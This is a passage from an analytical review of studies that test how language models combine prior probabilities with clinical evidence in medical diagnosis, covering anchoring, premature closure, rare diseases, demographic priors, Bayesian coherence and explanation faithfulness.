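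Zeng and Zhang allowed for this by dividing each revision by the largest revision possible in that direction, and the asymmetry remained for moderate and strong evidence. It was largest among the patients with the lowest earlier estimates, where a correct reasoner would show the reverse if the evidence were equally strong in both directions. But it may not have been equally strong. Oxygen saturation cannot exceed 100%, so a patient at 96% can lose seven points but gain only four, and slower breathing adds little information about someone who was already breathing normally.

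### Whether a 26-point shift is too large

In the third experiment, changing the supplied risk estimate from 10% to 90% while keeping the patient's measurements the same raised Qwen3-8B's new estimate by 26.2 points. In a similar experiment on drugs that raise blood pressure, the estimate rose by 24.5 points. Zeng and Zhang present this as susceptibility to earlier judgements.

Bayes' rule suggests a different interpretation if the supplied figure is a genuine prior. The table shows the probability a correct reasoner would reach from each starting point, depending on the strength of the evidence in the notes.

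| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | From a prior of 10% | From a prior of 90% | Correct shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uninformative) | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| 9 | 50% | 99% | 49 points |
| 25 | 74% | 99.6% | 26 points |
| 81 | 90% | 99.9% | 10 points |

The shifts are the same for evidence of equal strength against the need for a ventilator. A reasoner who fully trusted the supplied figure would move by only 26 points if the notes were very informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 25. Qwen3-8B's reading of the notes was far less informative than that. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.545, where guessing would give 0.5. A shift of 26 points therefore looks too small as a use of the prior.

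The shift is an error of overuse only if the supplied estimate adds nothing to the evidence already in view, which was probably the case in this experiment. The prompt did not disclose that the figure was arbitrary, but it presented the figure as the model's own previous assessment and left the fields for its reasons empty. The notes also summarised the previous 24 hours, and every snapshot fell within the first 24 hours of the stay, so the notes covered nearly everything an earlier estimate could have been based on. Using that estimate as well would count the same evidence twice.

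In a hospital, the earlier estimate might instead come from a doctor who had examined the patient and seen things that aren't in the numbers. The same 26-point shift could then be too small. An evaluator who wants to call such a shift a bias should tell the model where the earlier estimate came from, and vary that source too. A model that changes its answer as much for a random figure as for a specialist's opinion is making a mistake, however the shift is interpreted.

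Warning Qwen3-8B that its previous assessment might be wrong or outdated didn't help much. It reduced the pull towards that assessment by 1.3 points but made the estimates slightly less accurate. Zeng and Zhang also tried accepting the earlier assessment's influence only when several measurements had changed in the same direction. Among revisions that changed accuracy, the share that reduced it fell from 60% to 47%, but the rule accepted the revised estimate in only 5.6% of cases.

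These experiments show how one small model combines its inputs. Because its predictions are so close to chance, the results give little evidence of how a model that could do the task would weigh an earlier judgement.

### Asking for a diagnosis too early

Staged cases can also reveal premature closure, by showing when a model first commits to an answer and whether it later changes that answer. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on MINT, a benchmark of 1,035 exam-style cases split into parts and revealed over several turns. In one condition, the model received the question and answer options first, with an instruction to wait until it had enough information. In the other, the question came only after all the evidence.

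The table gives accuracy for five of the models on the 600 MedQA cases. The first column is for the condition in which the whole case was given at once, and the next two are for the condition in which the question came first.

| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
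| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

First answers were much less accurate, and Fang and colleagues conclude that early commitment is the main reason models do worse when a case unfolds over several turns. But even a perfect reasoner should be less accurate when it has only part of the evidence. The final answers are a better test of premature closure, because an early commitment does lasting damage only if the model fails to revise it.

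The first four models did well by that test. GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of the MedQA cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%, and it ended up about as accurate as when the question came last. Med42-v2-70B, a model with additional medical training, scored 11 points lower than when the question came last. Its early answers may have lowered its accuracy, but it may also have been worse at following instructions over many turns.

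Med42-v2-70B answered in 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options, before receiving any facts about the patient. Its first answers therefore can't reflect the case evidence and amount to an options-only test. GPT-5-mini answered this early in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

Claude had the opposite problem. When the question came first, it never committed to an answer in 21.7% of the MedQA cases, even after seeing all the evidence. Its 93.2% accuracy must leave those cases out, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. An evaluator who only rewarded waiting for more evidence would miss this failure to answer.

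### Laboratory results as a trigger

Fang and colleagues also changed when the laboratory results appeared in a case, keeping everything else the same. When the results came at turn 2 of ten, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately afterward in 75.0% of cases, compared with 13.9% when they came at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10. The researchers describe laboratory results as a lure that makes models answer too soon.

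The comparison exaggerates the effect of position. In a similar set of nine-turn cases, GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 on average, so it would already have answered many cases by turn 5, and those could no longer count. A fairer measure would include only the cases still unanswered when the results arrived, and would also compare how often the model answered at turn 2 when a different kind of finding appeared there. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, so they are also imprecise.

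Answering after a laboratory result is often reasonable. Early answers reduced accuracy relatively little when the diagnosis depended on such results, as in many infections and hormone disorders. Errors were more frequent in fields such as dermatology and neurology, where these results matter less. When a striking result leads to a diagnosis too soon, the evidence has received too much weight, much as in the chest-pain failures in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*. It would be wrong to count such an answer as prior-driven just because it came early.

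### Exam questions with no correct option

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, measured something different under the same name. They deleted the correct option from half of 500 MedQA questions and half of 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, a collection of medical questions from African countries. The right response to these questions was then to choose none of the remaining options. The table shows how often five models chose one anyway.

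| Model | MedQA | MedQA, cautious prompt | AfriMed-QA | AfriMed-QA, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

One explanation is that the models chose an option because the multiple-choice format implies that one is correct, and half of the questions in the test did have a correct option. The ordinary prompt weakens this explanation because it explicitly allowed a model to leave the choice empty, but permission alone does not give a model a reason to abstain. When the cautious prompt required models to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct, every model chose an option less often. Apart from Grok 3, the models lost only about one point of accuracy on the intact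 questions. They could evidently recognise many of the faulty questions when the instructions required it, so much of the original rate of choosing an option on those questions probably reflects how the models understood the task.

Claude Opus 4.7 still chose an option in about two-thirds of the altered questions after the stricter instruction, which the format can't easily explain. Some of those choices may have been defensible. In the earlier study by Bedi and colleagues, a clinician confirmed "None of the other answers" as correct in only 68 of 100 questions. If about a third of the questions here similarly still had an acceptable option, a perfectly careful model could have chosen one in those cases.

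The remaining error is a failure to reject a list of wrong answers. Premature closure is a poor name for it, because the patient description was complete and the models could not have stopped gathering evidence too soon. Whether the prior was responsible depends on whether they picked the usual diagnosis for such a patient or the option that best fitted the findings. The models also had to state their confidence. If it was just as high on the altered questions as on the intact ones, they had not detected that every option was wrong. A sharp drop would suggest that they had detected this and answered anyway.

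Handler and colleagues used a definition of premature closure closer to the usual one and tested models on 861 open-ended health conversations, many of which left out information that a doctor would want. Depending on the model, 21% to 45% of responses counted as premature closure. The range was 73% to 96% when the missing information concerned a problem with no obvious danger signs, and 5% to 36% when the problem might be urgent.

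Here too, "premature closure" covers more than settling on one diagnosis. In an example about unexplained hand tremors, Grok 3 listed many possible causes, gave interim advice and recommended follow-up care. This response counted as premature closure because Grok 3 had not asked for more information, although listing many causes is almost the opposite of settling on one. The ordinary prompt had also asked for a "clear, direct" response, which discourages questions.

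### Weak first lists and strong final diagnoses

Doctors usually start with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the first findings, and narrow it as results arrive. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues at the hospital network Mass General Brigham tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 published teaching cases. They revealed each case in stages, asking for a differential first and a final diagnosis later.

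Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors preserve their uncertainty.

The scoring accounts for part of the contrast between differentials and final diagnoses. A differential passed only if it included every correct condition and excluded every incorrect one. A model that judged each of eight conditions correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right in only 17% of cases. A final diagnosis usually has one answer, so the strict rule lowers its score much less. In the study's regression, which used the proportion of correct responses, differentials scored only about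 21 points below final diagnoses, so many of the failed lists were probably partly right.

The failure rate also doesn't show that the models settled on one answer, because a list that is too long counts as a full failure too. Counting omitted conditions separately from wrongly included ones would test the claim. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off and did not test doctors on the same cases, so the results can't show that models are worse than doctors at this stage.

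Another 2026 study, published in *Science*, suggests that they may not be. OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases, and epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes it as especially promising early in care, when information is limited. One measure counted the model as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in its list, which is far easier than matching a list exactly. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the emergency task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time.

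### Systems that choose their own evidence

In the Mass General Brigham study, the model received the next set of results regardless of what it had written. Microsoft tested a system, MAI-DxO, that has to obtain the evidence itself, and described it in *Science* in October 2026. The system starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to diagnose. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Develops AI Tool That Can Diagnose 'Sequentially' Like A Doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO coordinates these choices through a simulated panel of clinical experts.

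Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The first comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors, because specialists would handle many of the hardest cases in practice. The test was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not measure patient outcomes.

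This result is compatible with poor early differentials, because Microsoft scored the diagnosis the system gave after gathering its evidence. The models in the Mass General Brigham study also did best on final diagnoses. A system that starts with an incomplete list can still recover if it orders a test that reveals the missing disease. MAI-DxO is also structured to choose tests, whereas Rao and colleagues tested general models in their default form.

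Without such a structure, choosing the evidence can be the main difficulty. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, selected 181 cases that a model could diagnose correctly when it saw everything, then made it request the facts one at a time. After three requests, it was right in 33.1% of cases. The model then saw the complete case, without the diagnosis, and picked out the most useful facts. Given only the first three of these, it was right in 73.5%. (The paper's appendix names DeepSeek V3.2 as the model for this experiment, while its main text names GPT-5.5.)

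Inefficient requests caused part of the gap. A quarter of them were for information the model already had, and another 16% matched nothing in the case. But when Ling gave the model the same number of facts in both conditions, the gap was still about 30 points. In 65% of cases, the model did not reach the fact it later ranked as most useful within six requests.

Choosing facts after seeing the results is a large advantage that no doctor has. For example, a biopsy looks like the obvious test once it has shown cancer. The 73.5% is therefore an upper reference point, and better questioning could not be expected to reach it.

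A wrong diagnosis in an interactive test may mean that the model ignored the deciding fact or that it never obtained it. Ling separated the two by adding a missed fact to cases the model was getting wrong. In a group of 33 cases, adding the fact ranked most useful corrected the diagnosis more often than adding another fact from the same case, by an average of 39 percentage points. If the added fact corrects the answer, the model could use the evidence but had failed to ask for it. A model that still gets the answer wrong may be relying on its prior or may not know what the fact means.

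## Comparing answers with prevalence and training-text frequency

An evaluator can check whether a model's answers, or its errors, correlate with how common each disease is among patients or in the training text. Unlike swap, removal and staged tests, this observational approach leaves the cases unchanged, and it works on existing results, including those from real patients. Its weakness is that common diseases differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, textbooks cover common diseases at greater length, so a model may do better on them for reasons unrelated to its prior.

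### Diagnosis by counting words

In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well a program could diagnose by counting words in a model's training text. They used 719 MedQA questions that describe a patient and ask for the most likely of five diagnoses. GPT-4o picked five short clinical phrases, such as "double vision", from each description without seeing the options. The program then counted how often each candidate diagnosis appeared in the training text, and how often it appeared within 1,000 tokens of each phrase.

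The counts go into a simple form of Bayes' rule that treats the findings as independent within each disease:

score(d) = log C(d) + sum over findings x of log [C(d, x) ÷ C(d)]

C(d) is the number of times diagnosis d appears, and C(d, x) is the number of times it appears near finding x. The first term is the prior, and the terms in the sum are the likelihoods. With k findings, the formula simplifies to:

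score(d) = sum over findings x of log C(d, x) − (k − 1) × log C(d)

The program adds 0.001 to every count, because zero has no logarithm, and chooses the diagnosis with the highest score.

One question describes a 35-year-old woman with double vision, a drooping eyelid and weakness that gets worse with exercise. The correct answer is myasthenia gravis, which appeared about 172,000 times in one of the training texts. Multiple sclerosis, another option, appeared about 1.6 million times, yet the program ranked it last. The number of times myasthenia gravis appeared near "muscle weakness" was 29% of its total count, compared with about 2% for multiple sclerosis.

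The program therefore measures how closely a diagnosis is associated with the findings. Jia and colleagues conclude that "surface distributional priors" can explain much of the models' performance, but in the terms used here, most of the score comes from likelihoods. A baseline that used only the prior would always choose the option with the most mentions, and would have answered "multiple sclerosis".

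The program answered 46.7% of the questions correctly using counts from Dolma, the training text of the open model OLMo. OLMo Instruct 7B answered 44.1% correctly, and guessing would score 20%. The program scored 44.5% using counts from RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training text for Meta's first LLaMA models, and LLaMA 65B scored 47.0%. Neither difference between program and model was statistically significant.

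### Equal scores from different answers

If OLMo were doing something like this counting, it should succeed on the same questions as the program, but the overlap was only slightly above chance. Both were right on 24.8% of the questions, compared with 20.6% (0.467 × 0.441) expected for two unrelated methods with these scores and 44.1% for complete overlap. The small excess over chance may only mean that some questions are easy for any method.

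Shared errors are more informative than shared successes because two systems can reach the right answer in many ways but have fewer reasons to pick the same wrong one. The published figures imply that OLMo and the program were both wrong on 34.0% of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 13.5%. They therefore agreed on 40% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with the 25% expected from random choices among the four wrong options. For LLaMA 65B, the rate was about 31%. OLMo's errors may partly follow associations in its training text, but the question writers may also have made one wrong option more tempting than the others.

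The low overlap doesn't rule out a larger role for text frequency. The program is crude, so a model that had learned a better version of the same statistics would often disagree with it. The program matches exact phrases, and "throbbing headache" never appeared near "hypertensive emergency", the correct diagnosis for one patient. Adding synonyms moved that diagnosis from fourth place to first. The program also counts related findings as separate evidence. For a five-year-old girl with early puberty and an ovarian mass, three of the five phrases were about hair, and the program chose a hormone disorder over the correct answer, an ovarian tumour.

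Both models are old, and OLMo is also small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 94.1% of the MedQA cases in MINT correctly, about twice the program's score, so counting of this kind can't explain most of a current model's success. Outsiders also can't repeat the test on most leading models because their developers keep the training text private.

### Three causes of errors on rare diseases

A model that does worse on rare diseases may have too strong a prior, may have learned too little about those diseases, or may have received too little evidence to identify them. Its wrong answers help distinguish these causes.

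| Cause | Diseases named in wrong answers | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Too strong a prior | Common diseases that resemble the true one | Calculate the correct answer from known prevalence and likelihood ratios |
| Poor knowledge of the rare disease | Diseases the model knows better, whether common or rare | Ask which findings identify the rare disease |
| Too little evidence in the case | The most probable disease given the findings, often a common one | Ask doctors to diagnose from the same notes |

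Too strong a prior can't be the main cause of the wrong answers unless they favour common diseases. But any of the three causes could produce that pattern. Suppose the dengue clinic's only test has a likelihood ratio of 8 for a positive result. Influenza is nine times as probable as dengue before the test, so it is still more probable after a positive result. A reasoner that made no mistakes in weighing the evidence would therefore diagnose influenza in every patient with dengue, and all of its wrong answers would favour the more common disease.

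Even random wrong answers to very rare cases would seem to favour common diseases, because almost any other disease is more common. An evaluator can avoid this problem by counting how often the model confuses two diseases in each direction. Suppose a model calls 30 of 100 dengue patients "influenza" but only 5 of 100 influenza patients "dengue". If the evidence is about equally clear in both groups, the model favours influenza. The evaluator then has to work out whether the clinic's prevalence justifies a preference of that size.

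### Accuracy by prevalence

In *MoBayes*, which groups diseases by prevalence, GPT-5.4 correctly diagnosed 11 of 20 patients with common diseases (55%), 12 of 17 with diseases in the middle group (71%) and 7 of 13 with rare ones (54%). These counts barely support the paper's description of GPT-5.4 as degrading sharply on rare diseases. The description better fits a combined score that also falls when a model declines to answer. That score was 67 for common diseases, 80 for the middle group and 61 for rare ones.

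The separate Bayesian program in *MoBayes* correctly diagnosed 18 of 20 common cases, 12 of 17 in the middle group and 9 of 13 rare ones. Its accuracy fell more from common to rare diseases than GPT-5.4's did, although it applies Bayes' rule explicitly. In another run, the researchers replaced the real prevalence figures with equal starting probabilities for all diseases. The program then diagnosed 10 rare cases correctly instead of 8, but 11 in the middle group instead of 13, and its total stayed the same. With so few patients, this only illustrates how a weaker prior can help with some diseases and hurt with others.

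A further experiment in *MoBayes* partly controls for poor knowledge of rare diseases. GPT-5.4 estimated how often each of 18 diseases produces each symptom, and the researchers generated patients from those estimates. When GPT-5.4 diagnosed these patients, its combined score was 95 on common diseases and 75 on rare ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested on patients generated from its own estimates, scored 88 and 79. Since the patients matched each model's own estimates, ignorance of the rare diseases probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But the 50 patients in each test included at least one with each disease, so rare diseases were far more frequent than in a hospital, and a model that used real prevalence would lose points. *MoBayes* also doesn't analyse which diseases the wrong answers named, so it cannot show that the models favoured common ones.

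*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop in 2,000 records of patients with genetic and other rare diseases. Eight small open models ranked the correct disease first in roughly 40% of cases when it affected at least one person in 100,000. For rarer diseases, none exceeded 4.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, reached 18.6% on the rarer diseases, and 22.4% with its reasoning mode on.

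A program that only compared the patients' findings with published disease profiles scored 25.6% on the rarest group. The records therefore contained enough evidence to identify many of the diseases that the small models missed, so a lack of evidence is unlikely to be the main cause. Poor knowledge fits the results better, because the larger model did much better on the same records. A few diseases with many patients also account for part of the drop in accuracy. When every disease counted equally, the small models were still two to six times as accurate on the more common group.

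Jiang and colleagues also tried to separate prevalence from text frequency by comparing diseases that appear about equally often in text but differ in prevalence. The gap hardly changed, which suggests that text frequency is not the whole explanation. But they had too few matched diseases to be sure, because diseases that affect more people are usually also written about more.

In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 145 hospital patients with confirmed rare diseases. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of them, ranked the correct disease first for 20.3% of the 192 diagnoses and included it in its top ten for 40.1%. These low scores can't show whether the models favour common diseases, because the instructions asked for the ten most likely rare diseases, which ruled out answers such as influenza.

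The evidence in these cases was also hard to use. The average patient had 128 recorded findings, and the models did better when more of those findings matched the documented profile of the disease. Eiz AlDin and colleagues blame most failures on poor ranking, because patients whose disease the models missed still usually had at least one matching finding. But one match is weak evidence when some findings occur in more than 1,000 rare diseases. Poor knowledge or too little evidence could still explain the failures.

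### The lean towards "healthy"

*SUP-MIMIC* reports that models lean towards "healthy" answers, which here means answering "no" when asked whether an intensive-care patient has one named diagnosis. Thirteen models received measurements from the first 24 hours of the patient's stay and had to answer "yes" or "no", even if uncertain. The table shows how often five of them were right for patients with and without the diagnosis.

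| Model | Diagnosis present | Diagnosis absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.0% | 82.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 49.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 74.8% |

Answering "no" by default is one way to rely on the base rate, because most patients don't have any given one of the 200 diagnoses. *SUP-MIMIC* includes more positive cases than a hospital would see, so a prior suited to ordinary patients would produce too many "no" answers in the test. These wrong answers don't show a preference for common diseases, because a "no" doesn't name a disease.

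Judging by the models' confidence scores, a small adjustment would probably remove much of the imbalance. Lowering the threshold for "yes" from 0.50 to between 0.43 and 0.48 raised the share of present diagnoses they detected by 10 to 15 percentage points (from 52% to 65% for GPT-4o). If the scores were true probabilities, this would be equivalent to multiplying the prior odds by only 1.1 to 1.3. Lower thresholds also produce more false alarms, so whether the adjustment is an improvement depends on how harmful each type of error is.

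Poor knowledge may contribute too. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small model with medical training, detected 49.2% of the diagnoses that were present, while the much larger general model Llama 3.3 70B detected 36.4%. Some diagnoses, such as worn neck joints or a sleep disorder, are also hard to detect from blood tests and vital signs. Three doctors reviewed sample cases and agreed that the measurements were enough for a reliable diagnosis, but this may not be true of all 200 conditions.

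### Age, sex and race as a prior

Disease prevalence differs between groups, so a patient's age, sex or ethnicity can legitimately change the prior. In *MoBayes*, giving the Bayesian program separate prevalence figures by age and sex raised its accuracy from 70% to 74%, or two more patients out of 50. It is difficult to decide when a model gives such details too much weight.

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a patient's sex should affect the probability of a diagnosis. Suppose 20% of men and 33% of women with a certain complaint have a disease. The odds are 1 to 4 for men and 1 to 2 for women, so being a woman doubles them. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 81 would then raise the probability to 95% for a man and 98% for a woman. The gap shrinks from 13 points to about 2, but the ratio of the odds is still 2, provided that the finding is equally informative in both sexes.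 A model overuses the patient's sex if it multiplies the odds by 10, and ignores relevant information if it gives both patients the same probability. The rate at which a model's diagnosis changes after a gender swap can't separate these errors, because the correct diagnosis may be the same for both patients.

An influential 2024 study by Zack and colleagues examined these questions with GPT-4. According to Young and Matthews's summary, GPT-4 failed to reproduce the demographic diversity of medical conditions and wrote stereotyped descriptions of patients. Such descriptions show which groups a model associates with a disease, but they measure its prior only indirectly. When asked for a typical patient, even a model that has learned the true proportions may describe the most common kind every time. Diagnosis also requires the probability that a member of a group has the disease, which can be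 very low even when most people with the disease belong to that group.

Later studies measure the effect on diagnosis more directly. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) adopts Zack's method of asking for a list of possible diagnoses and recording where the correct one appears. It compares 500 lists for each version of a case, using one case for sex and another for race. In the sex comparison, the researchers also changed the patient's sex by altering the model's internal signals, without naming it in the text. The ranks shifted similarly, which suggests that the result did not depend only on the added words. However, the study can't show how often such shifts occur or whether they match real differences in prevalence, because it uses only one case for each comparison.

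Another method removes the clinical evidence. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) describes prompts that give only a person's race, ethnicity or gender, to isolate the demographic prior in predictions of diabetes. In the United States, diagnosed diabetes is most common among non-Hispanic Black adults and least common among non-Hispanic White adults, so a difference in predictions between groups is not in itself an error. The study had found that adding demographic details improved the models' predictions, but after this probe it concluded that the improvement might come from unstable shortcuts about groups instead of evidence about individuals. An evaluator who also has the full cases can compare the odds ratio between groups with and without the clinical evidence, which should be about the same in both conditions.

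### Checking a model's probabilities against each other

Published figures for prevalence and likelihood ratios don't exist for every case. A coherence test avoids the need for them by asking the model for its own. It asks for the prior, the probability of a finding if the disease is present, the probability of that finding if the disease is absent, and the posterior. Bayes' rule then determines what the posterior should have been:

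posterior = prior × P(finding if present) ÷ [prior × P(finding if present) + (1 − prior) × P(finding if absent)]

Suppose a model puts the prior for dengue at 10%, and estimates that a finding occurs in 90% of dengue patients and 10% of other patients. For a patient with the finding, its posterior should be 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. If it answers 15%, it has given the finding less weight than its own estimates imply. With enough cases, an evaluator can put these stated figures into the regression with two weights.

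*BASIL* (2025) also asks the model for the overall probability of the finding, which provides another check. In the example, this should be 18%, the sum in the brackets. If the model answered 6%, dividing 0.09 by 0.06 would give an impossible posterior of 150%. *BASIL* limits calculated posteriors to between 0 and 1, but an evaluator should also record any outside that range, because they show that the model's answers contradict each other.

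*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* bases its main measure on the correlation between expected and observed updates. This correlation can be perfect even if a model makes every update half as large as it should be, so the evaluator also needs the slope of observed updates against expected ones.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally violated Bayes' rule when updating on evidence in the prompt, but performed drastically better when they could reason at length and run code. One test used invented classes of protein, so the models could not rely on memorised answers. This shows that models can calculate a posterior with extended reasoning and code, but they may not do so when a doctor simply asks for a diagnosis.

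### Zeros and the order of the questions

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports a coherence test showing that the numbers models state can easily mislead. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, were told that one of them had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Each model completed 420 sessions.

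Before the models were told about the surgery, their median probability that the man was the doctor was about 67% for Claude and 73% for GPT-4o. The models then estimated the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0% in at least 99% of sessions. An estimate of 0% makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the posterior must be 100% whatever the prior was. A test with such evidence can't show whether a model weights its prior correctly.

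Rounding can also create an apparent error. Suppose a model starts with a 33% probability that the woman is the doctor, and estimates that 40% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery. The likelihood ratio is 40, and the correct posterior is about 95%. If the model rounds the 1% down to 0%, the calculated posterior becomes 100% and its answer of 95% looks too low. Asking how many nurses in 10,000 perform surgery would reduce this problem, as would choosing evidence that is common under both possibilities.

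The zeros also weaken the title's charge of hypocrisy. Vitali and Banaji told the models that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" considered the man more likely to be a doctor. Both models rated this judgement poorly, which Vitali and Banaji call inconsistent with the models' own use of base rates. But if nurses never perform surgery, as the zeros imply, both people are certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. The models' low ratings for accuracy therefore fit the probabilities they had stated in the earlier experiment, though their harsh ratings for fairness may have had other causes.

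The order of the questions changed the answers too. When Claude estimated the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery before anything else, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%. When those questions came last, its median posterior was 95%. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means complete separation between the answers from the two orders, the effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people who did the same task. Asking about the evidence first may prompt a model to use it, so coherent answers in one conversation don't show that the model would use the evidence otherwise. Asking each question in a fresh session, as in staged tests, avoids this influence.

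## What written explanations and internal signals reveal

Asking a model why it chose a diagnosis takes much less work than building paired cases, and a doctor using the model may have little else to go on. Psychologists have long doubted such explanations when people give them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to it, rather than by looking back at how they made it.

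### The job applicant experiment

In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, praised her academic record, said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities, then reported how much each of these five factors had affected each rating. Because the factors varied between readers, the researchers could calculate their real effects. They also asked observers, who saw no file, how such factors would affect their ratings.

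| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98), since most people know that good grades make someone seem intelligent. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports had little relation to the real effects but still resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

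They apply the same standard to clinical psychologists, who could state roughly how much weight they gave to different test scores. The psychologists had learned those weights in training, so they could probably have stated them before seeing any patients. Similarly, medical texts contain the rule that a positive NS1 test points to dengue, so a language model can write that rule whether or not it affected the model's answer.

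Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of their statistical tests were inappropriate. One reanalysis of the job applicant data found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own reasoning. The original correlations are fragile because each is based on only five pairs of averages, one pair per detail. A correlation of 0.11 from five points is compatible with almost any true value. Averaging also hides any reader who correctly reported that the spilled coffee had affected her more than it affected others.

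Even if the claim about people is too strong, comparison with an observer is a useful test. At the dengue clinic, an evaluator could tell a second writer only that a feverish patient was diagnosed with dengue, and ask for an explanation. If the model's explanation is interchangeable with the second writer's, it contains nothing specific to the patient. It may still be true, as the readers' reports about intelligence were.

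### Comparing a model with an outside observer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its other answers. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer. It then predicts what the first model will decide about a real patient whose profile differs in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

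normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of the 30 possible percentage points, or 33%. Across 18 models, average gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Three of the seven datasets were medical, and the others covered employees leaving a company, bank marketing, personal income and moral dilemmas.

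For the observer comparison, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Outside model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
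| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues interpret the differences as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The differences are statistically reliable in all five model families, but an explanation from another model still delivered 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of what made the explanations useful was therefore available to any capable model that read the case. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar in people.

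The remaining advantage may not require introspection either. The same training shaped a model's answers and its general beliefs about heart disease, so an explanation based on those beliefs should fit its answers slightly better than another model's explanation would. Some of the models could also draw on reasoning they had written before answering, but the Gemma 3 models, which wrote no such reasoning, had an advantage too.

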